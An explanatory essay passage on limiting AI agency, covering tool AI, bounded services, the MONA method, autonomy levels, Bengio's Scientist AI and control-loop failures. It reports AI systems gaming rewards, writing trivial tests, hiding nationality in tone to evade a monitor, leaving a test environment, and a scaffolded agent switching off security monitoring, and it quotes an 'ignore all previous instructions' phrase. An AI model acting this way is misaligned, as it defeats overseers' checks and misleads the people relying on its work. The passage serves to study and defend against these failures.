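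Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, redescribed tools as "non-self-modifying planning Oracles" in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, he argued that a tool would be hard to build, and that it wasn't obvious that general AI would or should be one.

The obvious drawback of a tool is that a person has to do everything. Critics objected to Karnofsky that a tool would need to collect data, which is itself an action. He replied that the tool could recommend what to collect, and that people could stop reviewing particular steps once those steps had proved reliable. That is sensible engineering, but it could bring back the power to act, because each skipped review adds something the tool does by itself.

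### Separate services

Eric Drexler proposed limiting the breadth and persistence of individual AI systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he described general AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded task with bounded time and resources. A translation service, for example, receives a document, returns a translation and stops. It doesn't need a long-term goal or access to the user's bank account. Together, the services could do almost anything, including develop new services, without any single system having both broad powers and a lasting goal.

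The drawback is that someone has to divide the work and pass the results along. If a program does that job, the system can regain both breadth and persistence. Suppose a traveller uses one service to find hotels, another to translate their replies and a third to pay. A short program could store the traveller's request in a file and call each service in turn until it has a booking. The request then persists in the file, and the program can affect whatever the three services can affect, even though each service still meets Drexler's description.

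In a passage quoted in the essay *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler says he assumes that concerns about agents are important, and he did not claim that services would make agents irrelevant. The essay says that tools are likely to be key parts of any general AI that follows instructions and that people can debug, but that anyone who can build a safe agent from such parts can probably build a dangerous one too.

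### A shorter planning horizon

Designers can also train a system to plan only a short way ahead. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, tests this as a remedy for reward hacking, which is earning a high reward in a way the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. The paper focuses on hacks that take several steps, because each step can look harmless.

Ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions that lead to high reward later, even if nobody knows why they work. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the system on the current step only. In state *s*, it learns to choose the action *a* that maximises

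*rᴵ*(*s*, *a*) + *rᴬ*(*s*, *a*),

where *rᴵ* is the immediate reward and *rᴬ* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn to do things that pay off in the future, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

One MONA experiment used a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The program earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. A camera pointed at the hole, and the game ended when the camera detected a box going in. Suppose the intended route takes 10 steps, for a total of 1 − 0.10 = 0.90. If the program first blocks the camera with a box, it can put both boxes in the hole. Even if that takes 25 steps, it earns 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the later reward to the step that blocked the camera, so the program learns to block it. Under MONA, the program loses 0.01 for that step and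 earns no approval, because the overseer doesn't see how blocking the camera helps with the task.

The other two experiments trained a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivial tests that its bad programs could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

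In the other, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten version. Farquhar and colleagues set up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without knowing nationalities. It had learned to hide nationality in its tone, for example by describing an English applicant's finances more negatively than a Welsh applicant's identical finances. The model trained with MONA did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationalities, and changing an applicant's nationality made little difference to its performance.

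These results depend heavily on where the approval comes from. Farquhar and colleagues tried having a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and using its result as the approval for the first step. Hacking returned because the model learned to write summaries whose tone swayed the copy. The approval now depended on later steps, so training again rewarded the model for influencing them. At the extreme, if an overseer waits to see the final outcome and rewards each step accordingly, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning.

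Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a more practical kind of approval, replacing ideal approval with a trained model that predicted whether an action belonged to good or bad behaviour. In data released with the original experiment, the ordinary program hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, while the one with ideal approval never did and completed the task properly 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with the trained model, the program never hacked the reward, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low completion rate to short training, which lasted 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original. A program that rarely gets anything done also has few chances to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

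MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as writing a program that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. It also doesn't remove the incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer. And it would have trouble producing a move like AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which expert players took for a mistake until the game was over. An overseer who couldn't see the point of the move wouldn't have approved it.

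A system with short-sighted training can still behave as if it looks ahead. Language models learn to predict one word at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might pursue long schemes because of a character it acquired elsewhere in its training. In January 2025, they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time because developers could probably still detect and fix reward hacking before it caused a catastrophe. Bengio's account of the agents that cheated and tried to avoid detection in the summer of 2026 casts doubt on that advice.

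### Keeping some of the control

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face, 2025) treats agency as something people hand over in stages. Its scale describes how much of a program's operation depends on a model's output.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs; the program just prints its output | Everything |
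| Router | Which of two or more paths the program takes | What happens on each path |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Which functions are available |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing, unless they step in |

Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research and considered how each level affects values such as safety, privacy and efficiency. They conclude that the risks to people grow as people give up control. Some benefits grow too, since an agent that needs less supervision saves more time, but they find no clear benefit that requires the top level. They cite a 1980 case in which American warning computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people found the error by comparing different warning systems. They had no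 accident rates for each level, so their conclusion rests on reasoning and on precedents like this one.

Developers can also easily move a system from the fourth level to the top level by accident. At the fourth level, they choose which functions the model can use. If they add one function that runs commands on a computer, the model can write and run any program, which puts the system at the top level.

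Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose measuring and adjusting agency inside the model. They divide it into three parts, each with its own slider: preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps the same preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking anyone), and goal persistence (how long it keeps trying when it meets obstacles). An agent that helps run a power grid might be set to low rigidity and independence but high persistence, so that it does its job reliably and still defers to people.

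The sliders would work by changing the model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers would first train a probe to estimate, say, persistence from the numbers passing between the model's layers. They would also find a direction, *v*, in which changing those numbers raises or lowers the estimate. If *h* is the activity at some layer, the system replaces it with

*h* + *αv*,

and adjusts *α* until the probe's reading matches the slider, which runs from −1 to 1. Regulators could then require tests at standard settings, set limits for each industry and ban settings above a ceiling, while insurers could charge more for higher ones.

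Boddy and Joseph report no experiments and say the idea needs testing. They build on 2024 work by Yida Chen and others, who used similar probes to read and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Agency may be harder to adjust. When Arghal and colleagues altered a model's internal activity as it solved mazes, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer. The slider is also a control loop with the probe as its sensor, so it has the same problem as the thermostat on the other side of the wall from an oven. If the probe measures the wrong thing, the loop will hold the reading steady, but the model's persistence could still change. A scaffold could also restore persistence from outside the model. If a model with the slider turned down gave up after two failures, the scaffold could repeat the request until the task was done.

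### Plans that include an agent

So far, agency has returned because people put it back, but a tool might also recommend that they do so. In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best plan to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be the cleverest of them. For many goals, the best plan would then be to turn the tool into an agent that pursues the goal. This might not be obvious from the plan, which could be a complicated scheme that turns the tool into an agent as a side effect, or one that leads people to consult the tool constantly and do whatever it recommends.

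A commenter replied that tools are passive, so a tool told to do one limited thing and stop will stop. Armstrong answered that a tool can stop after suggesting a plan, and that plan can still create an agent. Another critic asked for probabilities and compared the argument to refusing to build bridges because earthquakes exist. Armstrong admitted that he had shown the problem only in a toy case, and that finding out how far it applies to real systems would take much longer. Ordinary tools give some reason for doubt. Google Maps has never recommended that a driver let it control the car, because it searches only among routes on a map. Armstrong's argument applies to tools that search among all kinds of plans, including plans about software.

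*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a hypothetical tool of this kind, a language model that only predicts text and has no memory, goals of its own or way to act. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests ordering them online. When the owner asks for a better way, it writes a short program. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs all the code. If the owner ran the program, some of that code might call the model again to improve the program, and in the story it grows into a swarm of programs that does nothing but pursue paperclips.

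The model in the story doesn't need to want to become an agent. It suggests the program because that is a good answer, and it could write such a program after reading enough about how people use language models. The essay concludes that the danger comes from very good answers to broad questions, and that agents are just the most convenient way to carry them out. If the owner forbade the model to call itself, the best answer might be to call a different model. But the essay also accepts that the owner can decline to run the code, and that this is much easier when no agent is trying to get it run. The story's swarm also depends on a long series of successes from untested code, so the story's first step is much more plausible than its last.

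A tool can also pick up goal-directed behaviour by imitating the people who wrote its training text. Gwern had thought the idea of a tool containing something like an agent was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, turned out to be good at playing the part of one. GPT-3 had learned this just by predicting text, so removing reinforcement learning from a model's training doesn't remove every source of goal-directed behaviour. What the model imitates depends on its prompt. For example, a request to continue a story about an ambitious schemer may produce a competent scheme.

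### A question-answering model in a loop

A simple example shows how much the surrounding software matters. Suppose a company wants its website to load in under one second. An employee could ask a chat model how to speed it up, read the answer and decide what to do. Instead, the employee writes a short scaffold that measures the loading time every ten minutes. If it is over one second, the scaffold sends the model the measurement and a record of the commands already tried, and asks what to run next. The scaffold then runs whatever command the model returns and adds the result to the record.

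Suppose the first command clears some old files, which cuts the loading time from 3.0 seconds to 2.4. The second compresses the images, which cuts it to 1.3. The third cuts it to 0.9 by switching off the program that the company's security staff used to monitor the server, which had been slowing the server down. Each command was a reasonable answer to the question, but the staff have lost the sensor in their oversight loop.

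The table scores the system twice, first as the model alone and then as the model, the scaffold and the record together.

| Ingredient | The model | The model, scaffold and record |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | None from the website | A new measurement every ten minutes |
| Goal | A good answer to the question | A loading time under one second |
| World model | Broad, from training | The same, plus what has worked on this server |
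| Planning | Some, within one answer | Some, and it can change course after a failure |
| Persistence | None after the answer | Until someone stops the scaffold |
| Breadth of action | Text | Any command that the scaffold's account can run |
| Level on the scale from Mitchell and colleagues | Simple processor | Fully autonomous agent |

The test that Kenton and colleagues proposed also gives different results for the model and the larger system. Suppose the server changes so that compressing images makes the site slower. If the model gets the original question again, with no news of the change, it will give the same advice. The larger system will measure the slowdown, record it and try something else, so it adapts to the effects of its actions.

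The model's weights are the same in both columns, so a rule that applied only to models would not cover the change. The company could undo much of the change without altering the model, by running the scaffold from an account that can't switch off monitoring or by having an employee approve each command.

### Why people build the loop

The employee had a good reason to write the scaffold, which was to stop doing the work by hand. Gwern argues that people will usually have such a reason. For example, they would rather be driven to their destination than be given excellent directions and have to drive themselves.

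The person in the loop also becomes a bigger obstacle as the machine improves. Suppose a machine takes nine minutes to do a job and a person takes one minute to approve it. If the machine becomes ten times as fast, the whole process takes 1.9 minutes, and the approval is more than half of that. However fast the machine gets, the process will never take less than a minute. Gwern applies this principle, known as Amdahl's law, to high-speed trading, where a firm that waited for human approval would lose to one that didn't. People can also stop improving the result. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first chose most of the moves. Later the person chose among the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

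Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can do anything a tool can, because it can always choose just to answer, so a good enough agent should never do worse. It should often do better, because it can choose what to read, which data to learn from and how long to think. But many of Gwern's examples are choices made inside a computation, such as which part of a picture to examine closely. A system can make those choices without being able to send an email. The examples show that a good predictor needs some freedom in how it thinks, but not that it needs the power to act on the world. Gwern's economic argument doesn't depend on this one and has held up better.

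Karnofsky expected tools to be the normal form of advanced AI, and for some years after 2020 the best-known language models did mostly answer questions. That has changed. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are deliberately building agents because their customers want them. It adds that training a model to be more effective tends to make it behave more like an agent anyway, and cites OpenAI's o1, which left its test environment to repair a broken test. When Mitchell and colleagues wrote in early 2025, companies still avoided agents that could buy things on their own. By late 2026, ordinary subscribers could have an agent shop, browse the web and send email for them. Programmers routinely use agents that write and run their own code, the level of agent that Mitchell and colleagues said nobody should build.

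### What a partial cut is worth

A cut in agency that people can undo may still prevent harm while it lasts. Suppose a scaffold runs a command every ten minutes, or 144 a day, and one command in a thousand would do serious damage. Without a reviewer, this would happen about once a week. A reviewer who catches 90% of the bad commands reduces it to about once every ten weeks. If the reviewer gets tired of reading so many commands and catches only half of the bad ones, it happens about every two weeks, which is still half as often as with no reviewer.

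That calculation holds only if the bad commands are honest mistakes. If the system has learned to write commands that look harmless to reviewers, the 90% could fall to almost nothing. Limits on what the system can reach hold up better in that case because they don't depend on anyone noticing a bad command. If the system's account lacks permission to delete the backups, the system can't delete them, whatever its reason for trying, unless it finds a way around the restriction. Deleting the system's notes after each task doesn't depend on anyone noticing either, and it leaves the system less information for continuing a plan.

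Partial reductions in agency could also create a risk that appears only later. *LLMs as a planning overhang* considers a policy of restricting agents while promoting language models as tools. The tools would keep getting better at planning, and the first person to build an agent anyway could use all of that ability at once. The essay suggests that it might be safer to develop agents early, while they are still weak. Developers have since built strong planners and agents together, so it is too late to choose the order. But the argument still applies to any future ban on agents that leaves planners alone, because anyone could break the ban by adding a scaffold to an existing planner.

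## A predictor trained to have no goals of its own

Anyone can put a planner in a scaffold, so the planner's own design matters a great deal. Yoshua Bengio, scientific director of the Montreal research organisation LawZero, has proposed a design called Scientist AI. It uses a predictor that estimates how likely statements are to be true and has no goals of its own. Any goals are in ordinary program code around the predictor, and people can read and audit that code. In June 2026 Bengio and fifteen co-authors published the formal case for the design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, which argues that training is very unlikely to produce a predictor with hidden goals that lead to serious harm.

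### Recasting text as claims

Scientist AI first rewrites its training text as statements that are true or false, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate people's goals along with their writing. A sentence on a website becomes a record that a particular source made a particular claim at a particular time. Bengio and his co-authors give the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The record that the FAQ stated this is true whether or not the Earth accelerates upward. Similarly, a letter from someone begging not to die becomes evidence about that person rather than an example to follow. Only direct measurements, the outputs of computations and proven statements enter the data as plain facts.

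Training also makes the predictor estimate how likely each claim is to be true. If the data contain "someone claimed X", "X is true" must be one of the possible explanations for the claim. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all new products are safe, and that manufacturers describe 99% of the safe ones and 90% of the unsafe ones as safe. A manufacturer's assurance then raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90), or 52%. If a regulator approves 95% of safe products and 10% of unsafe ones, its approval raises the probability from 50% to 90%.

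The paper lists requirements for the rewriting but provides no program that does it. Some cases would be hard to sort, such as a number in a published table, which could count as a measurement or as its authors' claim. If the program wrongly records a claim as a fact, the predictor will learn it as true. In fields such as history and psychology, nearly all the data are claims. Bengio and his co-authors expect the predictor to learn the underlying facts anyway, because one fact can explain what many people say, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments should test.

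### Training toward a posterior

The next stage trains the predictor on these records. In Bayesian reasoning, one starts with a prior, which gives each hypothesis a probability before any data arrive, and updates it to a posterior. The prior here, *P₀*, covers possible causal models of the world and might favour those with short descriptions. Given the data *Dₙ*, the target answer to question *y* in context *x* is

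*Pₙ*(*y* | *x*) = *P₀*(*y* | *x*, *Dₙ*).

The predictor's answer is *Q*(*y* | *x*). Training reduces a loss, *J*(*Q*), which is zero only if the predictor gives the posterior probability for every question. Bengio and his co-authors call a predictor honest if its answers depend on the prior, the data and the kind of model, not on the effects of those answers. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has too little data or a bad prior.

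No computer can calculate this posterior exactly. For hard questions, a component called the Explainer proposes statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages its answer over several sets of statements. People can read the statements to see what the answer relied on.

### The scaffold and the guardrail

The scaffold decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor as a guardrail, by asking how likely some specified harm, *H*, would be if it released the answer and if it released nothing. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), written logit *p*. The scaffold withholds the answer if

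logit *Q*(*H* | release) − logit *Q*(*H* | withhold) ≥ *α*,

where the designers choose the threshold *α*.

Suppose *α* is 0.5. An answer that raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2% adds 0.69, so the scaffold withholds it. An answer that raises the chance from 30% to 40% adds only 0.44, so the scaffold releases it. This rule is better suited to rare disasters than to common harms. Small risks can also accumulate. If ten answers each add 0.4 and their effects add up, the chance of harm rises from 0.1% to about 5%, even though the scaffold released every answer. The paper sets a separate limit, *A*_safe, on the risk added over a whole deployment, but leaves designers to show that their threshold for single answers keeps the total below it.

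The same guardrail could check an agent's actions. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes installing a software patch. The predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness, and the scaffold compares these estimates with set limits. The rule assumes that doing nothing is safe, which isn't true for a Segway carrying a rider. The June paper says such cases need a separate analysis.

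### Consequence-invariant training

Consequence-invariant training never rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a predictor for the effects its answers have after release, or for effects that developers only predict or want. The rule covers the loss, the way each training step changes the predictor, and the choice of which saved version to keep. It forbids reinforcement learning that rewards a predictor for results in the world or for pleasing its users. It also forbids developers to keep whichever version made the most accurate forecasts after release, because forecasts can be accurate as a result of changing the world to match them.

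The predictor may still learn during training what its answers would cause, for example that a published forecast of a bank failure would start a run on the bank. The loss penalises it for misjudging the run but not for starting one. Developers may also train a later predictor on records of what happened after release, so some feedback can pass from one generation to the next.

Bengio and his co-authors define the property mathematically as a symmetry. Let *σ* be a relabelling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, such as swapping heads and tails for a fair coin that someone will toss next year. Let *σQ* be the predictor that results from relabelling *Q*'s questions in the same way. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such *σ*,

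*J*(*σQ*) = *J*(*Q*), and *ν*(*σQₜ* | *σQₜ₋₁*) = *ν*(*Qₜ* | *Qₜ₋₁*),

where *ν*(*Qₜ* | *Qₜ₋₁*) is the probability that a training step turns *Qₜ₋₁* into *Qₜ*. A loss that rewarded forecasts for making heads more likely would break the symmetry, because it would score a predictor and its mirror image differently.

The exact posterior has this symmetry, which limits how a predictor can steer outcomes. In one of the paper's examples, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and publishing any forecast from 25% to 75% for "up" makes that the true chance. A predictor could therefore steer the number by choosing its forecasts. But if a symmetric predictor pushes the number up at −3, it must push it down equally hard at +3. It can steer the number toward 0, which is its own mirror image, but not toward 5 from both sides.

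The protection therefore depends on how many such symmetries the world has, which the paper does not analyse. The symmetry is also hard to test from a predictor's answers, and Bengio and his co-authors have not worked out exactly how it relates to the plain-language rule.

### The bound

A partly trained predictor makes errors, and some patterns of error are dangerous. The paper calls a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of *H* by more than *A*_safe over the whole deployment, compared with never answering. To bound the chance that training produces one, Bengio and his co-authors group predictors into narrow bands according to their loss. At every step of training,

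probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C*_bad × *R*_shell.

*R*_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band before training, when their settings are random. *C*_bad is an upper limit on the factor by which training can multiply the fraction of dangerous predictors within a band. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Loss band | Dangerous before training, per billion | Multiplied by training | Dangerous after training, per billion | Share of training runs in the band |
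|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 2 | 5 | 10 | 10% |
| Middle | 4 | 20 | 80 | 30% |
| Low | 1 | 100 | 100 | 60% |

The chance of getting a dangerous predictor is 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.6 × 100 = 85 in a billion. The bound combines the worst figures from different bands, so it is 4 × 100 = 400 in a billion. If *C*_bad were 250 million, the bound would be 1 and would rule nothing out.

The paper gives no measured value for either factor and says that neither can be computed directly in practice. Researchers could show that *R*_shell is not small by finding many dangerous predictors in one band, but failing to find any would not show that it is small. The proof takes only a few lines once one assumes that *C*_bad is finite. The case for safety depends on the arguments that both factors are small.

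### Whether serious harm needs coordinated errors

The argument starts from the claim that serious harm requires many errors that fit together. In the paper's example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which requires the guardrail to wrongly approve 100 critical replies to each user. If 1% of the predictors in a band made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 errors would be 0.01¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

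Bengio and his co-authors say that this figure only gives a sense of scale and that their theorem doesn't assume independence. But independence accounts for nearly all of the effect. Suppose 1% of the predictors in a band share the mistaken belief that flattery never harms anyone. That belief alone, without any hidden goal, could lead them to approve all 10,000 replies, and the dangerous fraction would then be 1%. The theorem would still hold, but *R*_shell would be too large for the bound to be reassuring.

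Some harms also need only one error, such as releasing instructions for making a pathogen. The argument is mainly about harms that require many errors or very large ones.

### Whether dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss

The paper supports the claim of rarity with geometry. Think of a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each possible question. Predictors in the same band have arrows of about the same length, but the arrows can point in different directions. Only arrows that point largely along the dimensions that matter for the harm are dangerous. If all directions are equally likely, the fraction of arrows with at least a share *v* of their squared length along *m* of the *d* dimensions is at most

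exp[−(*d*/2) × *D*], where *D* = *v* ln(*v*/*b*) + (1 − *v*) ln((1 − *v*)/(1 − *b*)) and *b* = *m*/*d*.

Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, 100 of them matter for the harm, and a predictor is dangerous if 5% of its squared error lies along those 100. The average share is 1%, and the formula gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁸⁹ on the fraction of predictors that are dangerous. But a neural network's answers to related questions tend to go wrong together. If its errors could vary in only 100 independent ways, and one of those mattered for the harm, the average share would still be 1%, but the upper bound would be about 13%. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that dangerous predictors can be far more common if harmful errors lie along directions in which many predictors differ.

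Evidence about the bands that matter most is also hard to get. *R*_shell concerns predictors with random settings, almost all of which predict badly. The bound requires that even the extremely rare random networks that predict well can't carry out a complicated harmful plan. That is easy to believe of a typical random network, but the rare good predictors might contain much more complicated machinery. Ordinary sampling would almost never find one, so the paper suggests borrowing methods from statistical physics that can search for rare states.

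### Whether training favours dangerous predictors

Training could still make dangerous predictors more common. Consequence-invariant training removes the most obvious reason this could happen, since nothing in the loss rewards harm. The remaining possibility is that training favours some feature that happens to be more common among dangerous predictors.

An inner optimiser, a part of a trained network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal, could create such a correlation. *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that the model that best fits the data is likely to be a consequentialist, a system that chooses according to expected results, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb. A commenter objected that developers make predictors by fitting a model to past observations and extrapolating from it, not by trapping an agent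 in a box.

Bengio and his co-authors reply that an inner optimiser is dangerous only if it sustains a coordinated pattern of wrong answers, and that such patterns are rare whatever causes them. They expect the Explainer to expose some inner optimisers, because an explanation that doesn't support its conclusion increases the loss. The predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes a long plan harder to carry out. But they accept that a network could contain knowledge that never appears in its explanations.

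This reply answers only part of the worry. An inner optimiser uses the same goal for every question, so it could coordinate thousands of errors, as the false belief about flattery could. If networks with inner optimisers also predict well, or if training finds them easily, one of the two factors could be large even though nothing rewards harm. To check this, Bengio et al. propose comparing predictors with equal losses to see whether anything that training responds to, such as gradient size, reveals which ones are dangerous on a stand-in for the real harm.

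The paper also offers a simpler result that doesn't limit what training favours. With enough computing power, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so the guarded system is safe if it would be safe with that posterior. This result doesn't cover a predictor whose developers stop training early.

### What the bound leaves out

The bound covers only harm from the predictor's own misalignment. The table lists the main exclusions Bengio and his co-authors name, each with an invented example and a similar fault in a simpler control loop.

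| Exclusion | Example | Similar fault in a simpler loop |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, uncoordinated mistakes | The data contain too few cases of a dangerous drug interaction | An inaccurate thermometer |
| Misuse | Someone asks which poison is hardest to detect | Someone sets a dangerous target |
| Agents built on the predictor | A scaffold picks whichever action should raise sales most | A factory programmed only for maximum output |
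| Several predictors interacting | Two banks' predictors keep reacting to each other's forecasts | A heater and an air conditioner with different setpoints in one room |
| Hostile inputs | A supplier hides text in a document to make a product look safe | A false landing signal |

Several of these are ordinary control failures, and all of them can involve a predictor with no goals. The agent in cases of misuse and hostile inputs is a person, not the predictor.

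Rewriting text as claims gives some protection against hostile inputs. If a document contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", the predictor receives a record that someone wrote them. The guarantee doesn't rely on this protection, and an attacker might target the program that does the rewriting.

The bound also measures danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, not by what would happen. If the data give no hint of a hazard, a predictor can count as safe under the bound even though using it would cause a disaster. Designers also have to specify *H*, which Bengio and his co-authors call a very difficult normative question.

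In September 2026, Lu and Bengio presented Scientist AI as one layer of protection among several. They sorted the failures behind that summer's agent incidents into ten kinds. They attributed five, including weak passwords and inadequate monitoring, mainly to the system around the model, two (deception and gaming the task) mainly to the model itself, and the other three to both.

### Answers that change the world

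A forecast can change the outcome it describes. Suppose a founder and her investors ask how likely her startup is to succeed, and will work harder and invest more if the answer is encouraging. The predictor treats the release of an answer as a cause with effects it can estimate. The scaffold then looks for a self-consistent answer, one that remains the predictor's estimate once people have read it. In symbols, the released answer *q* should satisfy

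*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)),

where "do" means that the system releases *q* regardless of why it might have chosen *q*.

There may be several self-consistent answers. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true if the founder heard them. The scaffold has to choose, and the paper by Bengio and his co-authors requires it to follow explicit rules that people can audit. One acceptable rule is to prefer the answer with the lowest predicted chance of harm. If no answer is self-consistent, the scaffold can release one that comes close. The developers therefore choose the rule, and their code applies it.

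Jobst Heitzig, who works at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and is not part of the project, thinks the system should not choose at all. If it did, the startup's future would depend on considerations that the founder's question never mentioned, and a capable system might learn to choose in ways that led to outcomes it favoured. Heitzig would have the system report a range fixed by a mathematical rule. A simple version of the rule starts from the chance of success if the system gives no answer. For example, that chance might be 40%, but announcing 40% would lower it to 31%, announcing 31% would lower it to 23%, and so on down to 10%. The system would then answer "10% to 40%". This version assumes that people don't react more extremely to a range than they would to the single numbers in it.

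This removes the choice for each question, but someone still has to choose the rule. Heitzig also describes a rule that includes every self-consistent answer, which would give the founder a range of 10% to 90%. That rule treats the possible futures more evenly but gives her very little information. Heitzig considers the work complementary to Scientist AI, but notes that Scientist AI's scaffold releases a single answer and would need changes to use a range.

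### From predictor back to agent

In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in April 2026, the host Rob Wiblin raised the objection that the predictor would be too easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask it how likely each possible action is to achieve a goal, then take the action most likely to succeed. Bengio agreed, and said he now intends to build an agent roughly this way. He said his earlier presentations had focused too much on predictors without agency, when the world wants agents. Fortune (2026) had already reported his plan to build more capable systems on top of an honest core model.

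The agent's search for good actions could exploit the predictor's mistakes. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful action in 10,000. If an agent tries 50,000 harmful actions, about five will pass on average. Bengio described this danger for an agent that is much more capable than a separately trained guardrail, and compared it to the prompts people use to get around a chatbot's restrictions. As part of the remedy, the predictor would estimate how reliable each answer is, and the system would reject questions it couldn't answer reliably. This works only if the reliability estimates don't fail on the same questions as the answers.

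Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the design would be as technically solid in practice, and think it may arrive too late because other AI is advancing quickly. Bengio replied that even a 1% chance of catastrophe justifies trying several approaches. He also said that a worldwide dictatorship built with AI is now probably more likely than an accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. Scientist AI would do little to prevent such a dictatorship, since its guarantee doesn't cover misuse.

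### LawZero's progress

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. Wiblin reports that a model on the scale of the leading companies' would cost billions of dollars, which is still far more than this commitment.

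The first product would probably be a guardrail. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) describes it as a system that would watch, judge and block the models that companies already run. In April, Bengio expected the next year or two to require a lot of engineering. The June paper reports no experiments with a trained Scientist AI, and in September Lu and Bengio were still writing about its "design requirements" and gave no test results.

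A complete Scientist AI would not start from an existing language model. As a cheaper experiment, Bengio and his co-authors suggest further training such a model on rewritten data with the new loss, then checking whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. An improvement would support the idea of recasting text as claims, but it would not measure *R*_shell or *C*_bad for the complete design, because the model in the experiment would already have learned to imitate people.

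## How feedback loops fail with no agent in them

The safety bound for Scientist AI does not cover false inputs, badly chosen targets or predictors that react to one another. Similar faults occur in furnaces, aircraft and nuclear reactors, none of which plans anything or has a reason to resist correction. Engineers can calculate some of these failures exactly, and those caused by delay are the easiest.

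### Late corrections

Let *x*(*t*) be the error at step *t*, such as the number of degrees by which a room is too warm. At each step, a controller with gain *k* subtracts *k* times the error it has measured. If the measurement is up to date,

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *k x*(*t*) = (1 − *k*) *x*(*t*).

With a gain of 1.2, the controller overcorrects slightly, so each error is a fifth the size of the last and has the opposite sign. Any gain between 0 and 2 eventually brings the error to zero.

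Now suppose that each reading arrives one step late:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − 1.2 *x*(*t* − 1).

In the table, a disturbance first pushes the error from 0 to 10. The late controller still has the old reading of 0, so it does nothing. It then subtracts 12, which leaves −2. At the next step it subtracts another 12, because its latest reading is still 10.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
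|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error with current readings | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Error with readings one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

To find the gain at which this starts to happen, try a solution of the form *x*(*t*) = *λᵗ*. Substituting it into the equation for a general gain *k* gives

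*λ*² − *λ* + *k* = 0, so *λ* = (1 ± √(1 − 4*k*)) / 2.

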